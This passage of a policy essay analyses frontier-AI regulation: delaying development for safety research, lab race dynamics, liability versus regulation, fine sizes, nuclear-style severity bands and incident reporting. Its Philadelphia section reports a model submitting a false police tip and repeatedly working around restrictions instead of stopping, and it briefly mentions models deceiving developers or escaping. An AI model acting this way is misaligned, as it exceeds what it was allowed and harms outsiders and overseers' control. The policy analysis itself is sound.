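Going full speed in Gan's scenario fails all three tests. Learning first carries an 8 percent risk at the lowest workable productivity, so it passes two tests and fails the strictest. But Jones compares developing AI with never developing it, while Gan's policy only delays it. Even a regulator that would accept a 25 percent risk rather than give up AI forever should delay it for a year if that removes most of the risk.

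The delay would mean losing lives as well as services. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. If AI would halve that rate, about 0.4 percent of people would die because of a year's delay. If we count only lives and the catastrophe is human extinction, the delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. Gan's policy would easily meet that test even if the risk at full speed were 5 percent, because it would lower the risk by more than 4 points.

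Jones's results on spending also support delay. In his baseline, society spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year to remove about a third of a percentage point of extinction risk. Giving up 13 percent of five years of AI services to remove several percentage points is a better trade, unless those services make up most of the economy. Both arguments for delay fail if safety research achieves little.

### Rivals

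The deadline in Gan's model represents a rival that never reacts. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, instead models the rivals' decisions. Gan (2026) writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that firms in that model choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety.

In a hypothetical race, two labs compete for a $100 billion prize, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $200 billion. Each lab chooses to be fast or careful. The winner has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it was fast and a 2 percent chance if it was careful. Labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a fast lab beats a careful one 90 percent of the time.

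| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 10 percent | $30 billion each |
| One fast, one careful | 9.2 percent | $71.6 billion for the fast lab, a loss of $8.4 billion for the careful one |
| Both careful | 2 percent | $46 billion each |

Each lab does better by being fast, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a rule that made them both careful. A rule that binds only one lab barely lowers the risk, unless that lab is far enough ahead to win nine times in ten while being careful, in which case the risk falls to 2.8 percent. A country acting alone therefore gets most of the benefit of a strict limit as long as the delay the limit causes is shorter than the country's lead, but loses most of that benefit once the delay exceeds the lead.

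The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Lifland and colleagues explain that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If they are wrong about this, the same ceiling is much harder to keep. Applying Gan's formulas to shorter deadlines gives:

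| Delay allowed | Productivity that any policy needs | Productivity that learning first needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |

In response to the fear of losing the lead, Amodei argues that developers who slow down together need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. This is a good answer to rivalry between American companies, since one law can bind them all, but it does not cover China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz endorses Amodei's further argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. How strict those precautions can be depends on the size of that advantage, and estimates of it are rough.

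The benefit of a lead also depends on what happens after the careful developer finishes. Gan's scenario assumes that the danger then ends, perhaps because advanced AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If a rival instead follows at full speed with its own independent 75 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.92 × 0.25, or 77 percent, even though the first developer's own risk is only 8 percent. If both had gone at full speed, the chance would have been 94 percent. A strict national limit can therefore remove most of the risk from one country's developers while leaving most of the world's risk in place.

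Some protection doesn't require giving up any lead. In the companion paper, Gan considers taking extra compute for safety research from customers instead of from the work that makes models more capable, so that every advance still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months of development. If most of the extra safety research happens early in that period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the full-speed risk is lower. Learning first reduces the risk much more, but a government could require this shift in compute without waiting for any other country to agree.

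## Matching duties, inspection and penalties to severity

A limit on risk works only if breaking it costs a developer more than complying with it. For many harms, developers already face that cost because victims can sue. Regulators need to know where the threat of a lawsuit is enough and where they have to add duties, inspections and penalties.

### What lawsuits can deter

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge often favors liability, since a developer usually knows its product better than officials do. Running costs often favor it too, because courts cost money only after harm has occurred. Regulation can be better when the firm couldn't pay for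 the harm or might not be sued.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put most of this into a formula. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h, the firm has assets y, and the chance that someone sues is q. Society wants the lowest total of x + p(x) × h, but the firm minimizes

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y).

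A firm with $50 billion in assets that could cause a $1 trillion loss can bear at most 5 percent of the harm (50 ÷ 1,000). If the chance of a successful lawsuit is one half, the firm expects to bear at most 2.5 percent.

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The safeguard would avert an expected $5 billion a year in losses to society but at most $250 million in losses to the firm, so the firm would refuse to buy it. The firm also has no financial reason to shrink a $1 trillion disaster to a $50 billion one, since either would take everything it owns. For a $1 million harm, by contrast, it pays in full whenever a victim wins in court.

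Some small harms also never reach court. If a faulty product costs 100,000 people $10 each, the total is $1 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $10. A regulator that collects complaints can act on the total.

In Shavell's numerical example of combining liability and regulation, firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator has to set one standard for all of them because it can't tell them apart. Without liability, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

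| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better on its own | Best standard if firms are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90 percent | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65 percent | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50 percent | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the more dangerous firms fear lawsuits enough to spend more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard for everyone. In the last row, no firm spends more than the standard requires, even though the most dangerous one could pay for 60 percent of the harm it might do. The case for regulation is much clearer for an AI developer that could pay for only 5 percent.

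### Attempts to strengthen liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability makes a successful lawsuit more likely but doesn't increase how much the developer can pay. In the example above, it could raise the firm's share of the loss from 2.5 percent to at most 5 percent.

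Compulsory insurance would add money, and another $50 billion of cover would double the maximum share to 10 percent. But it would give the developer a reason to be careful only if the premium depended on the developer's safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on nuclear power, deals only with insurable catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that reducing insurable catastrophes should also reduce existential risks, to the extent that the two are correlated. This is plausible for a fault such as poor security, which could lead to either, but less plausible for a danger that appears only in the most capable models.

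Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. Suppose one trillion-dollar disaster occurs for every 1,000 such near misses. Charging the developer $1 billion for each near miss would make its expected payments equal the expected loss from disasters, and a firm with $50 billion could pay $1 billion but not $1 trillion. But a court would have to estimate the 1-in-1,000 ratio, and the developer would have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

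A related idea is to charge companies more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) finds that this can benefit society by discouraging companies from giving products too much autonomy. It can work well when the same research makes both ordinary and extreme failures less likely. A firm that pays $3 million for every $1 million accident has good reason to prevent such accidents, but research that prevents only catastrophes saves it none of that money. When research aims specifically at extreme risk, no liability rule is fully efficient, and the later version of the paper, in *The Economic Journal*, adds that regulation limiting the risk can do better.

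### When liability beats rules made in advance

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favorable to liability. In its model, two technologies compete, and people discover a technology's harms only by using it. Liability does at least as well as a tax on proven harms, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst.

Suppose each advance adds $100 to a technology's value, and a harmful technology does $150 of damage in total. After one advance, a harmful technology does more harm than good, but after two its benefits exceed the damage by $50, so a lasting ban would give up something useful.

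Liability can improve on the tax because it also makes firms account for unproven harms. Suppose technology A is known to be harmful, B has a one in three chance of being equally harmful, and both have advanced twice. With a tax on A, its net value is $50 and B's is $200, and a fifth of the economy chooses A. Liability lowers B's expected value to $150 and raises the share choosing A to a quarter, which is the best result for society.

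This ranking holds when the damage is between the value of one advance and the value of two. If the damage exceeds $200 in the example, two advances could not make up for it, and Gans accepts that the case for prohibition is then stronger. Limits on what firms can pay also weaken liability, even though the model makes both the technology's supplier and its user pay. The advice from Gans and Shavell is therefore compatible, with liability suited to moderate harms that firms can pay for and regulation suited to catastrophes.

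### How large a fine must be

A fine can punish a missing safeguard before any disaster, while the firm still has money. If breaking a rule saves a firm G and the chance of being caught is q, the expected fine is q × F. Obeying is cheaper when

F > G ÷ q.

To deter a firm that would save $200 million by breaking a rule and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine needs to be more than $800 million.

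The EU's AI Act sets maximum fines for companies as a share of worldwide yearly revenue or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The maximum is 3 percent or 15 million euros for developers of general-purpose models, and 7 percent or 35 million euros for prohibited uses of AI. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the limits compare as follows:

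| Rule | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters at a one in four chance |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | $300 million | $75 million |
| EU, prohibited uses | $700 million | $175 million |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 |

None of these penalties would deter the firm that saves $200 million. The EU's fine of 3 percent of revenue reaches $800 million only for a company with about $27 billion in revenue. California would have to prove 800 violations to reach that amount. California's maximum penalty may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but it is far too low to make a company delay a profitable model.

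Inspection reduces the fine needed. If inspectors raise the chance of detection from one in four to one in two, a fine of $400 million is enough. A licence goes further by requiring a developer to show that its safeguards work before it starts. Customers and competitors can easily notice a company selling a model without a licence, but secret use inside the company is harder to detect.

A *stop order* requires a company to suspend an activity. If a model earns $10 billion a year, a 30-day suspension costs the company about $820 million in sales, slightly more than the fine in the example. The order also ends the danger from that activity while it is in force, whereas a company can pay a fine and continue the activity. A mistaken order costs the company just as much, so the company needs a quick appeal.

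### The nuclear colour bands

The US nuclear regulator, NRC, matches its response to the severity of a problem. When inspectors find that an operator's poor performance has weakened a plant's safety, NRC estimates how much this has raised the yearly frequency of core damage. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sorts these increases into four colour-coded bands, each covering increases about ten times as large as the one before. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the response.

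| Finding | Increase in yearly core damage frequency | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1 million | Routine inspections continue and the operator fixes the problem |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors review the operator's analysis of the causes |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, in which NRC checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| Red, or several Yellows | Above 1 in 10,000 for a Red | A still broader inspection, an outside review of safety culture, a meeting with NRC's commissioners and binding follow-up, with a shutdown order possible |

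The NRC's limits on the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter than its limits on the frequency of core damage alone, which is a less severe outcome.

The NRC orders a shutdown when it lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public, for example because managers have repeatedly failed to fix serious problems. This test does not depend on a colour rating or a numerical risk threshold. An AI regulator could use the same test for a developer whose safeguards keep failing, even if nobody can calculate the risk.

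An operator also can't avoid the extra inspection by waiting for a performance indicator to improve. If an indicator turns White and then returns to Green, the NRC keeps the matter open until it has completed the inspection.

NRC relaxed two parts of the system in 2026. The commissioners approved the changes in January (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), and *Change Notice 26-022* (NRC, 2026) added them to the manual in May. White problems no longer move a plant to stricter oversight if the operator finds them, although inspectors still follow them up. Several White findings together no longer trigger the response for a Yellow one.

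The second change seems a mistake. Three White findings that each add 8 in a million would together add about 24 in a million, well into the Yellow range, but the plant would get only the White response. One NRC commissioner warned during the vote that the agency needed to understand the combined effect of its changes.

The NRC aims to settle the final colour of a serious finding, which rates its severity, within 255 days. A reactor will still be there after that time, but an AI developer might have replaced the model. An AI regulator would therefore need to impose temporary restrictions before settling the severity.

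### Duties for each severity class

The invented regulator could add duties as severity rises:

| Severity class (invented) | Standing duties | Reports | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm | Keep records, answer complaints, correct errors | Totals every three months | Damages and modest fines |
| Serious harm | Also analyze causes and hire an outside auditor | Within 15 days | Large fines and limits on use |
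| Catastrophe | Also follow a safety framework, allow outside testing and be able to withdraw the model | Within 24 hours, including serious near misses | Stop order or loss of licence |

The duties for small harms make it easier for victims to get compensation. For example, a rejected job applicant can challenge a hiring tool only if the company has kept a record of the decision. The duties for catastrophes have to work before there are any victims. The developer writes a *safety framework*, which is a plan for identifying severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Outside testers check whether the plan works, and rapid reports give the government time to act.

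SB 53 contains parts of the strictest tier. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* says the law relies on companies to design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and on the government to check their claims. The report also says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and a recent incident shows that it may not.

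### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Police systems marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other actions Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

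SB 53 would probably not have required a report about a false tip in a spam folder. Its critical incidents involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That is reasonable if the law is meant only for catastrophes, but it leaves the police without a right to be told.

A shorter deadline alone would not have solved the problem, because the deadline is counted from the day the developer discovers the incident. Suppose a developer reviews its records every 90 days and then has 15 days to report. An incident goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, so the report arrives after about 60 days, roughly the delay in Philadelphia, without anyone breaking the rule. If the developer reviews its records weekly, the average delay falls to less than 19 days. A reporting rule therefore needs to state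 how often developers must review their records.

Reporting rules also need to cover testing and internal use, since a model can affect outsiders before any customer has it. The hypothetical regulator could count the false tip as both a small harm and a near miss, and require notice to the police within three days of discovery. Several cases of a model working around restrictions would then lead to a closer inspection, even if each had done little damage. Requiring a report within 24 hours on every stray message would be a mistake, because staff might miss an urgent warning among thousands of trivial reports.

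### Concealment

Reporting rules ask companies to hand over evidence against themselves. Suppose a developer discovers a near miss, and reporting it would delay a release at a cost of $50 million. If it hides the incident, there is a one in four chance that the regulator finds out and imposes the delay plus a fine. Reporting is cheaper only if

0.25 × (50 million + fine) > 50 million,

which requires a fine of more than $150 million. With a fine of $1 million, hiding the incident costs less than $13 million on average. Under Noema's proposal, if a near miss led to $1 billion in damages, the fine for hiding it would have to exceed $3 billion.

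The regulator can instead reduce the cost of reporting. If prompt reporting leads only to a short delay costing $10 million, a developer does better to report even without a fine, because hiding the incident still costs an expected $12.5 million. An NRC commissioner gave a similar reason for no longer counting White problems that operators find themselves, saying that this encourages operators to look for problems and fix them quickly.

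Such leniency creates disputes over who found a problem. In May 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to broaden its definition of operator-identified problems to include those found by modern detection programs. The request has some merit, since a company that installs good monitoring deserves credit for what it finds. But if the definition becomes too broad, operators will get credit for failures that would have been obvious anyway. Leniency should end when the same fault returns, or a developer could keep reporting it instead of fixing it.

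NRC handles deliberate violations and obstruction separately from the colour ratings because a risk estimate alone does not show how serious they are. It also pays close attention to whether employees feel free to raise concerns. NRC needs 20 findings in a year to identify a general problem with human performance at a site, but a single finding can be enough if more than one employee has become afraid to speak up. An AI regulator has at least as much reason to protect employees who report problems, since they may be the only people outside management who know about a near miss.

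### Uniform fines and scarce inspectors

A uniform fine is too high for some firms and too low for others. A $10 million penalty for any breach could close a small company that lost some records, while a developer that saves $200 million by skipping safety tests would treat it as a minor expense. A uniform fine also gives a developer that has already missed a reporting deadline no reason to avoid worse violations. SB 53 varies its penalties with severity, but its $1 million cap leaves little room to distinguish filing a document late from hiding a model's escape. The EU's percentage-based fines adjust for a company's size, which can differ from the danger it creates.

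Regulators also have a limited number of inspectors. Suppose the invented regulator can make 40 inspections a year and oversees 5,000 ordinary AI firms and 10 frontier developers. If it chooses at random, each has about a 0.8 percent chance of being inspected that year. The fine would then have to be about $2.5 million to deter an ordinary firm that saves $20,000 by breaking a rule, and the regulator would probably not inspect any frontier developer that year.

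The regulator would do better to inspect each frontier developer twice and use complaints to choose the other 20 firms to inspect. If 100 ordinary firms are breaking the rule and complaints identify them, 20 inspections catch a fifth of them, and a fine of just over $100,000 is enough to deter them. Complaints don't help against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so inspections of frontier developers have to follow a fixed schedule, with some unannounced.

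Budget cuts can weaken inspections without changing any safety rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has moved its cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three and reduced one engineering inspection team from seven people to six. A security weakness that appears at a random time and that only a cybersecurity inspection would find now goes undetected for 18 months on average instead of 12. AI developers could release several generations of models in 18 months.
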